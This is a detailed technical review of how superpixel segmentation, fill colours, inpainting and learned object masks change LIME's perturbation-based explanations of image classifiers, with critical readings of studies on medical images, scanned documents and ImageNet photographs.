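All of these methods except the grid assume that neighbouring pixels of similar colour belong together. This works inside an evenly coloured object, but the collie has two colours, and its chest is closer in colour to the snow than to the rest of the dog. Any rule that merges regions in order of colour difference would join the chest to the snow before joining it to the black body. Changing the settings can't fix this, because colour and position don't indicate that the chest is part of a dog.

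*LIMEcraft* (2021), which lets users draw superpixels by hand, reports that LIME's automatic division also fails when an object is partly hidden or the image is noisy. Scanned documents are difficult too, because a reader sees a paragraph as one block, but its pixels are dark letters on a white page. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), Telnoff, Boros and colleagues show that quickshift and SLIC break up the layout.

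Schallner and colleagues defend the tendency to cut too finely, arguing that many small segments lose little information. This makes sense when a later step can recombine the segments, but LIME has no such step, so evidence spread across several segments stays diluted. *Test super pixel segmentation*, an R Documentation page for the R version of LIME, warns that if the important features are in too many pieces, nearly every perturbed copy will be too damaged to recognize. It recommends fewer superpixels when the object fills more of the image, but gives no fixed number.

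None of these algorithms uses the model being explained. LIME's code passes only the image to the segmentation function and calls the classifier afterwards. With a fixed seed, two classifiers that rely on different evidence therefore get the same superpixels. By default, LIME explains the five most probable labels, and it uses one segmentation for all of them.

Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise collies by the red ball, because most collies in its training photographs were playing with one. With LIME's default quickshift settings, the ball shares a superpixel with the snow around it, so LIME assigns the ball's influence to the whole patch. LIME would highlight that patch, and a reader could easily conclude that the model relies on snow.

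## How much does the choice of superpixels change an image explanation?

The imaginary example of the collie and its ball shows how a segmentation can misdirect an explanation, but not how often this happens or how much it matters. To measure that, researchers keep the image and the classifier fixed, change the superpixels and compare the explanations. The explanations nearly always differ, but the size of the difference depends heavily on how researchers score them and what else they vary.

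### Overlap with regions that people marked

Schallner and colleagues ran an early comparison on microscope images of blood cells. They trained the image network ResNet-50 to detect malaria, and it reached 96% accuracy on test images. They picked 100 test images of infected cells, each with a single visible sign of the parasite, and marked the most relevant area by hand. The network recognised 85 of these cells as infected. For those 85, the researchers compared the marked area with the superpixel that LIME scored highest, using the Jaccard overlap computed on pixels instead of on lists of top units.

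| Segmentation | Mean overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb-Huttenlocher | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact watershed | 0.98 | 0.006 |

LIME's default comes last by a wide margin, but most of the gap is due to its settings. Tuning quickshift raised the overlap by 0.37, while switching from tuned quickshift to compact watershed added only 0.09. The other three algorithms appear only with tuned settings, so we can't tell whether SLIC would have beaten quickshift if both had used their defaults.

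Schallner and colleagues also tuned every algorithm to maximise the overlap they report, and they don't describe checking the chosen settings on separate images. The scores therefore show how well each algorithm can match parasites whose marked locations were used to tune it. They are weaker evidence of how well it would work on a new cell where nobody has marked the parasite.

The highest scores are also suspiciously close to perfect. If a parasite covers 400 pixels, an overlap of 0.98 leaves room for about eight misplaced pixels, and compact watershed would have had to come that close to a hand-drawn mark on almost every image. The paper doesn't specify how it counts pixels outside both regions. If it counts them as agreement, a small superpixel in the wrong place can also score 0.98, because a mark and a superpixel that each cover 1% of the image and don't overlap still agree on the other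 98% of pixels. Small, evenly sized superpixels would then score consistently high almost anywhere in the image. This is only a guess about the calculation, but it would fit the ranking, where the two algorithms with the most control over superpixel size are at the top.

Even a correctly calculated overlap measures plausibility, not faithfulness. If the network had learned to recognise infected cells by a trace of the staining process, a faithful explanation would highlight that trace and score close to zero. The network's accuracy doesn't rule this out, because a shortcut that works in the training images usually works in test images from the same source.

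Schallner and colleagues' ranking may not hold for large, uneven features, where they expect compact watershed to do worse and think Felzenszwalb-Huttenlocher might do best. They planned a second comparison on photographs of stressed tobacco plants, but abandoned it when the network reached only 50% test accuracy.

Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar (2024), in *Evaluating the quality of visual explanations on chest X-ray images*, compare LIME explanations based on quickshift, SLIC and Felzenszwalb-Huttenlocher with boxes that radiologists drew around abnormalities. They argue that Jaccard and similar overlap scores misjudge how alike two regions are in many situations. They prefer the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which treats the explanation and the expert's annotation as distributions and measures how far apart they are. This may be a better measure of agreement with radiologists, but it still measures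 plausibility.

Other comparisons disagree about which algorithm is best. In *Comparison of Segmentation Techniques for Enhancing LIME-Based Explainability*, a bachelor's project on brain-tumour scans, Ho (2026) varied one setting at a time for the same three algorithms. SLIC was fast and gave tidy maps, Felzenszwalb-Huttenlocher followed anatomical boundaries more closely, and quickshift caught fine detail but sometimes emphasised strong edges outside the tumour. Intermediate numbers of superpixels worked best with all three. In *Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Natarajan and Nambiar (2024) preferred quickshift to SLIC on one sonar image because its explanation covered more of the target. Both results are weak evidence, but together they are a reason not to assume that the malaria ranking applies to other kinds of images.

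### Shape, number and size

Segmentation algorithms usually differ in both how many superpixels they produce and where they draw the borders. Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva (2019), in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Classification of Lymph Node Metastases*, separated these two differences by matching the number of superpixels. They explained two networks that detect tumour tissue in small microscope images, and adjusted SLIC and Felzenszwalb-Huttenlocher until both produced as many superpixels as quickshift on the same image, typically 20 to 40. With 10,000 perturbed copies per explanation, scores typically differed by 0.001 or less between repeated runs. The largest scores were between 0.5 and 0.9, so sampling noise can't account for visible differences between the maps.

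The highest-scoring regions in the three maps usually overlapped at least partly, but their scores often differed. The differences were clearest in evenly coloured images full of tumour tissue. With Quickshift and SLIC, scores were low everywhere, while Felzenszwalb-Huttenlocher sometimes grouped most of the tissue into one giant superpixel that scored above 0.95.

This looks like the dilution of redundant evidence derived earlier, but in a real network. A reader who saw only the pale SLIC map might conclude that the network had no strong evidence of a tumour, although the prediction being explained was the same.

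Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues also tried square grids, from 9 squares to 576. The map from the finest grid was almost blank. When they added together the maps from seven grid sizes, the sum often resembled the average of the three superpixel maps, even though none of the grids followed the tissue. The researchers inspected about 40 images by eye and didn't score the agreement numerically. Their results suggest that the segmentation affects where the scores fall less than it affects how large they are, but don't show by how much.

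A simpler experiment isolates the effect of region size. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, made two images of a tennis ball on an empty background of 224 by 224 pixels. The ball was 84 pixels wide in one image and 19 pixels wide in the other. They explained the "tennis ball" prediction by sliding a square patch across each image and scoring each position by how much the model's output dropped when the patch covered it.

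On the large ball, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels all produced blank maps, because the classifier still recognised the ball from what remained. On the small ball, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was much larger than the ball, because a large patch can overlap the ball from many positions. The right patch size therefore depends on the object's size, which the person asking for the explanation may not know. A blank map could then mean that the model ignores the area, or only that the patch was too small.

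Bansal and colleagues also measured how much the number of superpixels affects LIME. They used SLIC to divide 1,735 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, into superpixels, and explained the predictions of four classifiers: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and a version of each trained to resist small changes to pixels. Changing the number of superpixels made the insertion score vary 130.5 times as much as changing LIME's random seed did.

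That figure exaggerates the difference for any single image. Bansal and colleagues averaged the insertion scores over all the photographs for each setting and then measured how much the averages varied. Random errors in different photographs largely cancel in an average. If they are independent, they shrink by a factor of about $\sqrt{1{,}735} \approx 42$. A change that raises or lowers most scores together does not shrink. Undoing the cancellation for the seed gives

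$$\frac{130.5}{42} \approx 3$$

For a typical photograph, the number of superpixels probably matters at least three times as much as the seed. The true ratio could be higher, because some effects of the superpixel count differ between photographs and cancel out in the average.

Even with the superpixel count fixed, explanations of one photograph under different seeds had an average structural similarity of only 0.56 to 0.71, depending on the classifier, where 1 means identical maps. An effect three times that of the seed is therefore large. However, the paper doesn't list the superpixel counts it compared, so users can't tell from it how much an explanation would change between, say, 50 and 100 superpixels.

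### Segmentation compared with the other choices

Segmentation is only one of several choices in a perturbation explanation, and most comparisons hold the others fixed. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling varied several together, combining three ways of dividing and masking the image with different sampling schemes, sample sizes and scoring formulas into more than 300 complete methods. They tested these methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, and three networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50), which took nearly a billion calls to the models.

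The target was 49 regions for both the grid and SLIC, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of region shape. The masks had soft edges, with the replacement strongest at the centre of a region and fading towards its border. This allowed two kinds of map. One gave every pixel its region's score. The other gave each pixel an average of nearby regions' scores, weighted by how strongly each region's mask had changed that pixel.

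The table gives the average Symmetric Relevance Gain in percent, where higher is better, for methods that used the same soft-edged masks. Prediction Difference Analysis scores a region by subtracting the average output with the region hidden from the original output. RISE scores a region by the average output with the region visible.

| Regions and map | Prediction Difference Analysis | LIME | KernelSHAP | RISE |
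|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, one score per region | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| SLIC, one score per region | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Grid, one score per pixel | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC, one score per pixel | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

With one score per region, replacing the grid with SLIC added 2.2 to 2.9 points, while the best and worst formulas differed by only 0.9 to 1.2, so the title's claim that segmentation matters more than the choice of method holds in this case. With one score per pixel, SLIC added only 1.0 to 1.6 points, about the same as the difference of 1.2 or 1.3 between the best and worst formulas. Smoothing had already helped the grid by 1.6 to 2.1 points and SLIC by only 0.5 to 0.8, probably because it blurs the grid's arbitrary borders.

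Sample size had a much larger effect than either. With randomly chosen regions hidden, LIME scored 6.8 with 50 perturbed copies, 24.1 with 400, and 25.8 with 4,000 or 8,000, depending on the network. The score at 50 is poor because a linear surrogate for 49 regions has 49 coefficients and an intercept, so 50 copies give it just enough equations to fit every output and no extra ones to average out irregularities. Prediction Difference Analysis and RISE only take averages, and both scored 16.0 with 50 copies. The choice of formula therefore matters a lot when there are few samples, but its effect becomes very small as more are added.

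Which copies were drawn also mattered. At the largest sample size, LIME scored 25.8 with random copies but 18.2 when the copies hid either very few or almost all of the regions, which resembles KernelSHAP's usual sampling. KernelSHAP's formula also did better with random copies, at 24.0 against 18.8. On these figures, drawing more samples is a better first step than looking for better superpixels for someone with a fixed segmentation and 50 samples. There is more reason to look at the segmentation when the sample size is already in the thousands.

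Each figure in the table averages results from methods that used many samples and methods that used few, so it doesn't show whether SLIC's advantage holds at the largest sample size. The study leaves out quickshift, LIME's default, and tests only one number of regions, so it doesn't show whether that default is a good one or how finely to divide an image. Even the newest of its three networks dates from the mid-2010s. Pihlgren and Främling also doubt that scores like theirs can fairly compare different kinds of map, a problem discussed in a later section.

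The study implies that papers comparing explanation methods as packaged software are partly comparing the methods' default segmentations. LIME, for example, normally comes with quickshift and RISE with a grid. Unless researchers give both methods the same regions and samples, they can't attribute the better score to the method's formula.

### Documents

SLIC did better than a grid on photographs, but both SLIC and quickshift break up the layout of scanned pages. Telnoff and colleagues tested how this affects LIME on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. They trained a ResNet-50 on it and explained the network's predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confuses.

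The study compared quickshift and SLIC with seven other ways of dividing the page into regions. One used only the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text. Another ignored the text and cut the page into a 4 by 4 grid. The remaining five kept the text boxes whole and divided the rest of the page with a grid, which ranged from a single cell to 30 by 10 cells. LIME replaced hidden regions with black in every case.

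| Division | Agreement between runs (Spearman) | Surrogate R-squared | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes, rest as one unit | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes, rest in 4 × 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
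| Text boxes, rest in 10 × 10 grid | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Text boxes, rest in 20 × 10 grid | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes, rest in 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

These numbers come from the paper's results table. In the paper's text, the plain grid has a deletion score of 0.389 instead of 0.126, and the deletion scores of quickshift and SLIC are swapped.

Text boxes alone have the best insertion and deletion scores, and quickshift has by far the worst insertion score. Telnoff and colleagues conclude that explanations become more stable and more faithful when the units match the structure of the document. The claim about faithfulness has some support, but the table suggests a different explanation for stability. The most stable division is the plain 4 by 4 grid, which cuts through text regardless of the document's structure. Adding progressively finer grids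 around the same intact text boxes lowers the agreement from 0.88 to 0.62, well below SLIC.

The stable divisions all have few units. Telnoff and colleagues find that agreement rises with the number of perturbed copies, but more slowly for images with more segments. Their results therefore support using fewer units on documents, whether or not those units follow the text.

R-squared is a poor guide to stability here. Quickshift's surrogate fits better than SLIC's, but its rankings are much less repeatable. Among the divisions with text boxes, R-squared rises slightly from the 10 by 10 grid to the 30 by 10 grid, while agreement falls. Both patterns are consistent with R-squared being inflated when there are many units.

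The faithfulness scores also depend on whether the rest of the page counts as a unit. Adding it as one extra unit leaves the text boxes unchanged but lowers the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18 and raises the deletion score from 0.03 to 0.36, probably because the test images differ. When only the text boxes are units, the lines, margins and white paper around them presumably stay visible throughout, so insertion starts from a recognisable page. When the rest of the page is also a unit, insertion starts from solid black, and the restored text has a black background until that unit is restored. Part of the text boxes' advantage may therefore come from an easier test.

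The two superpixel algorithms have nearly the same deletion scores as the finer grids, and quickshift even ranks second of the nine. A low deletion score can mean that the explanation found the right regions first, or that black patches almost anywhere on a page quickly confuse the network. Quickshift's very low insertion score makes the second interpretation more likely.

### A shortcut that superpixels can hide

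RVL-CDIP also contains a real counterpart to the collie's ball. Many of its documents carry a short printed identification code whose form depends on the document's category. Earlier research that Telnoff and colleagues cite found that networks rely on these codes in 25% to 50% of their predictions, and that covering the codes substantially reduces their accuracy. It also found that ordinary LIME explanations fail to reveal this shortcut.

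Telnoff and colleagues found that LIME ranked the identification code first in 15 of 60 documents when the units were text boxes. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39 and its lowest was 71.

In one example, SLIC merged the code with the paper around it, and the explanation highlighted the neighbouring regions instead. In another, SLIC split the code across several superpixels, but the pieces still received high scores because the network relied so heavily on the code. Text boxes avoid both problems because the recognition software usually draws one box around the whole code.

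The comparison is biased towards text boxes, the method the researchers favour, because they used its results to select the 15 documents. Text boxes therefore have a perfect record on those documents, and SLIC could only match it or do worse. A fair count would also include documents where SLIC ranked the code highly and text boxes did not, but the paper doesn't report how many there were. It also doesn't report covering only the code in each of the 15 documents to see whether the prediction changed. That test would show directly, without a surrogate, which explanation was right.

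The result is still credible, because independent evidence shows that the network uses the shortcut, and the way SLIC hides it is easy to see in the examples. But text boxes work here because the shortcut is text. If the network relied on a logo, a ruled line or a dark scanning mark at the edge of the page, an explanation that used only text boxes would have no unit for it and so could not rank it.

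## What does the model see when an image region is removed?

The segmentation determines which parts of an image the software can hide, but the model's response also depends on what replaces them. Telnoff and colleagues covered parts of their scanned pages with black, which made the remaining text look as if it were on black paper.

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 cannot skip a removed region. It slides small filters across the image, and each filter computes a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels, so every pixel needs a value. Setting pixels to zero in a photograph makes the region black, and the filters respond to the black patch and its sharp edges as they would to a black object.

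The simplest replacements are solid colours. LIME's default fills each region with its own mean colour, so a patch of grass becomes a flat green patch. The alternative is to fill every region with the same colour, such as black or grey. Blurring removes fine detail but keeps the coarse colours and shapes. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, find no clear justification for treating any of these as absence. Inpainting uses a second neural network to generate plausible content from the pixels around the removed region.

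CT scans have a more natural fill value than photographs do, because the value for air has a physical meaning that black lacks in a photograph. In *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026) explain a network that outlines lymph nodes and the spleen in CT scans, and they set hidden regions to the value of air, −1,024 on the scanner's density scale. But a block of air in place of an organ is still unlike any normal scan, and they acknowledge that their method may produce out-of-distribution inputs.

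### Why a uniform region can score zero

Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for linear models, introduced earlier, shows exactly how the replacement enters the score. It follows from the way LIME builds a perturbed copy, where each pixel of region $J$ has the value $z_J \xi_u + (1 - z_J)\bar{\xi}_u$, which is the original if $z_J = 1$ and the replacement if $z_J = 0$. Substituting these values into $f(x) = \sum_u \lambda_u x_u$ and collecting terms gives

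$$f(x) = \sum_u \lambda_u \bar{\xi}_u + \sum_J z_J \sum_{u \in J} \lambda_u (\xi_u - \bar{\xi}_u)$$

The first sum is the output when every region is hidden. The rest is linear in the presence vector, so a linear surrogate can match it exactly. The coefficient of region $J$ is therefore the inner sum, whatever the bandwidth. This sum adds up each pixel's weight times the difference between its original and replacement values.

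Suppose a patch of snow has 100 pixels, each with brightness 0.9 and weight 0.01. The patch contributes 100 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9 to the output, but its score depends on the fill:

| Replacement | Brightness of the fill | Score of the snow patch |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's own mean | 0.9 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 0.9 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| White | 1 | −0.1 |

A reader could easily take the 0 to mean that the model doesn't use the patch, and the −0.1 to mean that snow counts against the prediction.

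Replacing a region with its mean colour can give a score of zero even when the region isn't uniform. The differences between the pixels and their mean add up to zero, so the score is zero if the model gives every pixel in the region the same weight. In general, the score under mean replacement is the number of pixels times the covariance, within the region, between the weights and the pixel values. It measures whether the brighter pixels have the larger weights, and the region's overall brightness doesn't affect it.

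Real networks aren't linear, but a region scores zero under any model when its replacement is identical to the original, as with the black corner of the handwritten digit. Garreau and Mardaoui warn that an important region could score near zero when its replacement is close to the original. LIME's defaults make this more likely, because quickshift groups pixels of similar colour, and filling such regions with their mean colour alters them least.

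### How much do different colours hide?

In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) measured how well different fill colours hide image regions from Inception v3. They used SLIC to divide each of 100 ImageNet photographs into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 superpixels. They hid an increasing number of superpixels, from none to all, with 20 random patterns at each step. The fills were black, white, red, green, blue, pink, a random colour for each superpixel, and each superpixel's mean colour. For each altered image, they computed the squared difference between the probability the model gave its original top class and the probability it gave that class for the intact photograph.

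Filling the removed superpixels with mean colour changed the model's output least, and the gap between this fill and the others widened as the superpixels became smaller. The other seven fills gave similar results to one another. In the 2024 version of the study, Sokol and Flach used 100 patterns per step and more kinds of random colour, and mean colour again changed the output least.

In their dog photograph, hiding all but one of the 11 superpixels lowered the probability of "Eskimo dog" from 84% to only 78% when the hidden superpixels were filled with mean colour, to 56% when each had its own random colour, and to 15% when they were black. The 2020 version gives slightly different figures, from 83% to 77% with mean colour and to 9% with black. Under mean colour, the ten hidden superpixels together account for only six percentage points, so an explanation has very little effect to divide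 among them.

Sokol and Flach attribute this to a mosaic effect. Flat patches in the right colours still form a coarse picture of the dog, and smaller patches form a sharper one. Borders between patches of different colours also preserve part of the outline, which may be why random colours hid less than black in this photograph. Using a single fixed colour removes the borders between hidden patches, but not their borders with visible ones.

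They conclude that explanations of this kind should avoid mean colour. The experiment supports their claim about leakage, but it doesn't establish that black is a good replacement. Squared difference treats every change in the output as information removed. If black patches made the network predict some unrelated object, the probability of "Eskimo dog" would also fall, and black would appear to hide the dog very well. The results are also averages over many photographs, so two colours with the same average result could still produce different explanations of a single image.

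### The husky and the snow

These findings led Sokol and Flach to question the best-known LIME example, in which explanations highlighting the snow exposed a wolf-and-husky classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained badly. Sokol and Flach object that filling a superpixel of snow with its mean colour produces an off-white patch that still looks like snow, so the prediction would hardly change. In their view, this casts doubt on the explanation.

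A fill that resembles snow pushes the score of snow towards zero, so this effect, though real, should have made the shortcut harder to find. LIME highlighted the snow anyway, so the effect doesn't undermine this example. Ribeiro and colleagues had also chosen the training photographs so that snow would separate the two classes, which is a reason independent of LIME to believe the explanation.

Sokol and Flach used Inception v3 and other photographs instead of rerunning the original classifier. Their objection may not apply to the original study, because the 2016 paper describes grey fills, which would have changed the snow far more than replacing it with its mean colour would.

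The objection is stronger when a default LIME explanation doesn't highlight the snow, because the model may still rely on it. A mean-colour patch removes footprints and shadows but keeps the whiteness, so the explanation could miss the snow's influence on a model that responds only to its colour. Even when the explanation highlights the snow, it doesn't establish which property matters, since the model could be responding to the texture.

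### When the patches themselves change the prediction

Black fills have the opposite fault. Jain and colleagues found this when they removed 16-by-16-pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and compared ResNet-50, for which they blacked the patches out, with ViT-S, a small vision transformer. ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing.

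A photograph covered in black squares looks a bit like a crossword, and Jain and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 was responding to the pattern of the mask. They call this distortion missingness bias. The network's predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first, and once a quarter of the image was black, they were largely unrelated to the original content. This is a serious problem for LIME, which hides about half the regions in a typical copy of the image.

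Changing the fill didn't eliminate the bias. The average colour of the whole dataset, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel all gave similar results. Blur reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognise photographs that were blurred all over, so the fill still contained information about the original image. Larger patches also reduced the bias, while SLIC superpixels still produced a substantial amount. These tests don't include LIME's default fill, which is the mean colour of each region. It probably causes less bias than black because it changes the image less, but for the same reason it hides less information.

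Vision transformers cut the image into patches and convert each patch into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so software can drop the tokens for a hidden region without putting anything in their place. With dropped tokens, ViT-S usually kept its original prediction or moved to a related class, such as from flatworm to sea slug. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives similar examples of masked images that ResNet-50 misclassifies but transformers classify correctly when the masked tokens are dropped.

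Part of the advantage comes from the architecture, since ViT-S had much less bias than ResNet-50 even when Jain and colleagues blacked out its pixels. Dropping the tokens reduced the bias further, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a black-box method is supposed to work without. It also fits superpixels poorly, because Jain and colleagues drop every token that a hidden superpixel touches. Hiding a tiny superpixel where four patches meet would remove 1,024 pixels.

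### What the bias does to LIME

To see how the fill affects explanations, Jain and colleagues ran LIME with the eight colours made by setting red, green and blue each fully on or off, which include black and white. They compared the lists of top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the lists agreed hardly more than random lists would. This is compatible with Sokol and Flach's finding that fixed colours behave alike, because Sokol and Flach averaged the size of the change over many images and ignored which regions caused it.

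Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise. The explanations used 1,000 copies for 196 patches, and Jain and colleagues don't describe comparing repeated runs with the same colour. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly only because dropped tokens have no colour to vary.

The explanations were also tested by removing the highest-ranked patches and counting how many predictions changed. For ResNet-50, LIME's ranking did no better than a random one. But black patches change that network's predictions almost wherever they fall, so the test may not show whether a ranking is good. For ViT-S with dropped tokens, the model's own LIME explanation clearly did better than a random ranking.

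Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half their patches blacked out also made its own explanation stand out. But the retrained network may rely on different evidence from the original model, which is the one being explained.

Blacking out pixels can still cause missingness bias in a transformer. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a transformer that detects brain tumours. Blacking out irrelevant patches pushed its predictions towards "healthy" even though the tumour remained visible. An explanation based on those outputs could treat ordinary tissue as evidence of a tumour, because hiding that tissue lowers the tumour score.

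Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's outputs instead of changing the replacement. They transform the list of raw class scores $s$ into $Ws + b$, where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ a list of constants. They fit both so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the intact one. This requires access only to the model's raw scores, and it often reduced the bias more than retraining did.

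The benefit for explanations is less certain. LIME's coefficients are linear in the model's output, so if LIME explains the raw scores, $b$ affects only the intercept and $W$ only mixes the coefficients of different classes. The correction can do more when LIME explains probabilities, because a shift can move a probability out of the range where it barely changes. But the correction is also fitted to keep the original answer when the mask covers the tumour itself. With the correction, LIME and SHAP did better on brain scans in a test of whether the top-ranked features alone preserve the model's confidence. A model fitted to keep its answer under masking might pass that test more easily even if the ranking were no better.

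### Realistic replacements

Inpainting is meant to avoid both leakage and strange patches. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) starts with a photograph of a band-aid on which default LIME fails. LIME did not rank the band-aid first with any of eight simple fills, including black, the superpixel's mean colour and several averages of the surrounding colours. A fill can resemble the band-aid's colour, or the outline of the filled patch can reveal what was there. LIME ranked the band-aid first when LaMa, an inpainting network, filled the hidden regions.

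The inpainter can also restore the hidden object. In a photograph of rose hips, the superpixels left a thin rim of each fruit visible, and LaMa reconstructed the fruit from the rims. Lindl and colleagues therefore enlarge each hidden region by a few pixels. This removed the rose hips, but the enlarged regions also cover strips of neighbouring superpixels that the presence vector records as present.

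They compared LaMa with LIME's mean colour and with DeepFill, an older inpainting network, on Inception v3. The first column below measures how far the perturbed images are from real ones in Inception v3's features. For the second column, they crop the smallest rectangle around the highest-scoring superpixels and enlarge it for the model. The score improves when the crop is smaller and the model still recognises it. The last three columns use 100 photographs each and an enlargement of 5 pixels for both inpainting networks.

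| Replacement | Distance from real images (lower is better) | Crop score (lower is better) | Agreement over ten runs (1 is complete) | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 30.5 | −1.63 | 0.89 | 4.4 |
| DeepFill | 56.5 | −1.65 | 0.72 | 9.0 |
| LaMa | 6.7 | −1.73 | 0.85 | 12.4 |

DeepFill's images were further from real ones than images with LIME's flat patches, so an inpainter doesn't guarantee realism. LaMa's images were much closer to real ones, but its crop score improved only modestly. Its best score was −1.82, with an enlargement of 3 pixels, while scores for the middle half of the photographs spanned more than a full point. The crop score has the advantage of needing no replacement of its own, but it favours compact evidence, so a correct explanation that pointed to opposite corners of a photograph would score badly.

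Inpainting also makes "absent" less well defined, because LaMa's fill for a superpixel depends on which other superpixels are hidden, whereas LIME always fills it with the same colour. This dependence can help when an object covers two superpixels and disappears only if both are hidden. Lindl and colleagues suspect that it also contributes to the lower agreement between runs.

Replacing an image region can leave its content visible. To explain why a detector labels a face as fake, Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris (2025), in *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors*, fill regions from a nearly identical copy of the image designed to make the detector accept it as real. They test each explanation by altering its top-ranked regions and measuring how often the detector still recognises the fake, so lower accuracy indicates a better explanation. The new fill improved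 LIME and SHAP for all four types of fake but made RISE worse for two. For one type, the detector's accuracy after changes to LIME's top three regions was 6% with the new fill and 20% with the usual one. The test also makes small changes that mislead the detector, so it may favour explanations built from similar changes. The scores show only where small changes would make the detector accept the face as real, not what it would do without that part of the face.

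Filling hidden regions with realistic content doesn't solve the problem of the snow either. When one patch of a snowfield is hidden, the most plausible fill is more snow, so the image barely changes and the patch scores near zero, as it does with mean colour. An inpainter would probably paint something else only if nearly all the snow were hidden at once, which rarely happens when each of many snow superpixels has an even chance of staying visible. If a single unit covered all the snow, the snow would be completely hidden in half the copies, but a segmentation based on colour may not produce such a unit.

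## Do segments from learned models or from people give better explanations?

A perturbation method can hide all the snow in a photo at once, or the whole collie, only if each is a single segment. Grouping pixels by colour and position alone rarely produces such segments. A neural network trained to outline objects often can, and a person can draw them by hand. People find these segments easier to understand than superpixels, but it is much less clear that they better explain what the model being explained uses.

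### Object masks from Segment Anything

*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) replaces LIME's quickshift step with Segment Anything, a neural network that outlines the objects in a photograph and their parts. The method, DSEG-LIME, leaves the rest of LIME unchanged. It runs Segment Anything on a 32-by-32 grid of points across the image and collects the resulting masks. Many of these overlap, since a car and its door can each have one. DSEG-LIME then drops every mask smaller than 500 pixels.

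The remaining masks form a tree. For two masks $A$ and $B$, the software computes the share of $B$ that lies inside $A$:

$$\text{overlap}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}$$

Suppose a door covers 2,000 pixels, 1,900 of them inside the mask of a 20,000-pixel car. The overlap is 0.95 with the car as $A$, so the door becomes a part of the car, but only 0.095 with the door as $A$, so the car doesn't become a part of the door. LIME uses only the masks at the top of the tree, which aren't part of a larger mask.

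Some pixels still belong to no mask, and the software assigns each leftover area to the nearest segment, whatever the area contains. Raising the minimum mask size leaves more of these areas. In the collie photograph, the red ball covers only 79 pixels, so even a perfect mask for it would fall below the minimum, and the ball would merge with the snow as it does under quickshift.

A user can also ask for a second pass, which splits the highest-scoring segments into their parts and runs LIME again. In a photograph of an airliner, the first pass highlights the plane and the second highlights its body. A banana has no parts in the tree, so the second pass does not split its segment.

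### How DSEG-LIME scores

Knab and colleagues tested the method on 100 hand-picked images with the classifier EfficientNetB4. They tuned the older algorithms to produce about as many segments as Segment Anything, which averaged 21 per image, and used 256 perturbed copies per explanation. Each explanation consisted of up to three segments that scored well above average. The table gives the results with standard LIME.

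| Measure | DSEG | SLIC | Quickshift | Felzenszwalb-Huttenlocher | Watershed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that change when the explanation is removed | 72 | 39 | 33 | 43 | 44 |
| Predictions kept when only the explanation remains | 77 | 74 | 68 | 71 | 79 |
| Predictions kept when a background replaces the less relevant segments | 63 | 36 | 19 | 29 | 24 |
| Incremental deletion (lower is better) | 1.12 | 0.81 | 1.57 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
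| Size of the explanation, as a share of the image | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Seconds per image | 28.5 | 16.1 | 28.6 | 15.9 | 15.7 |

DSEG-LIME has its clearest advantage when the explanation is removed from the image. Watershed is slightly better at preserving the prediction when only the explanation is shown, and it shows less of the image. SLIC and watershed also do better than DSEG-LIME on incremental deletion, which removes segments one at a time until the predicted class changes. With three other variants of LIME, DSEG's incremental deletion score falls to between 0.44 and 0.50, while the scores of the older segmentations hardly change. Knab and colleagues don't explain this drop, so it is hard to use the measure as evidence for or against DSEG.

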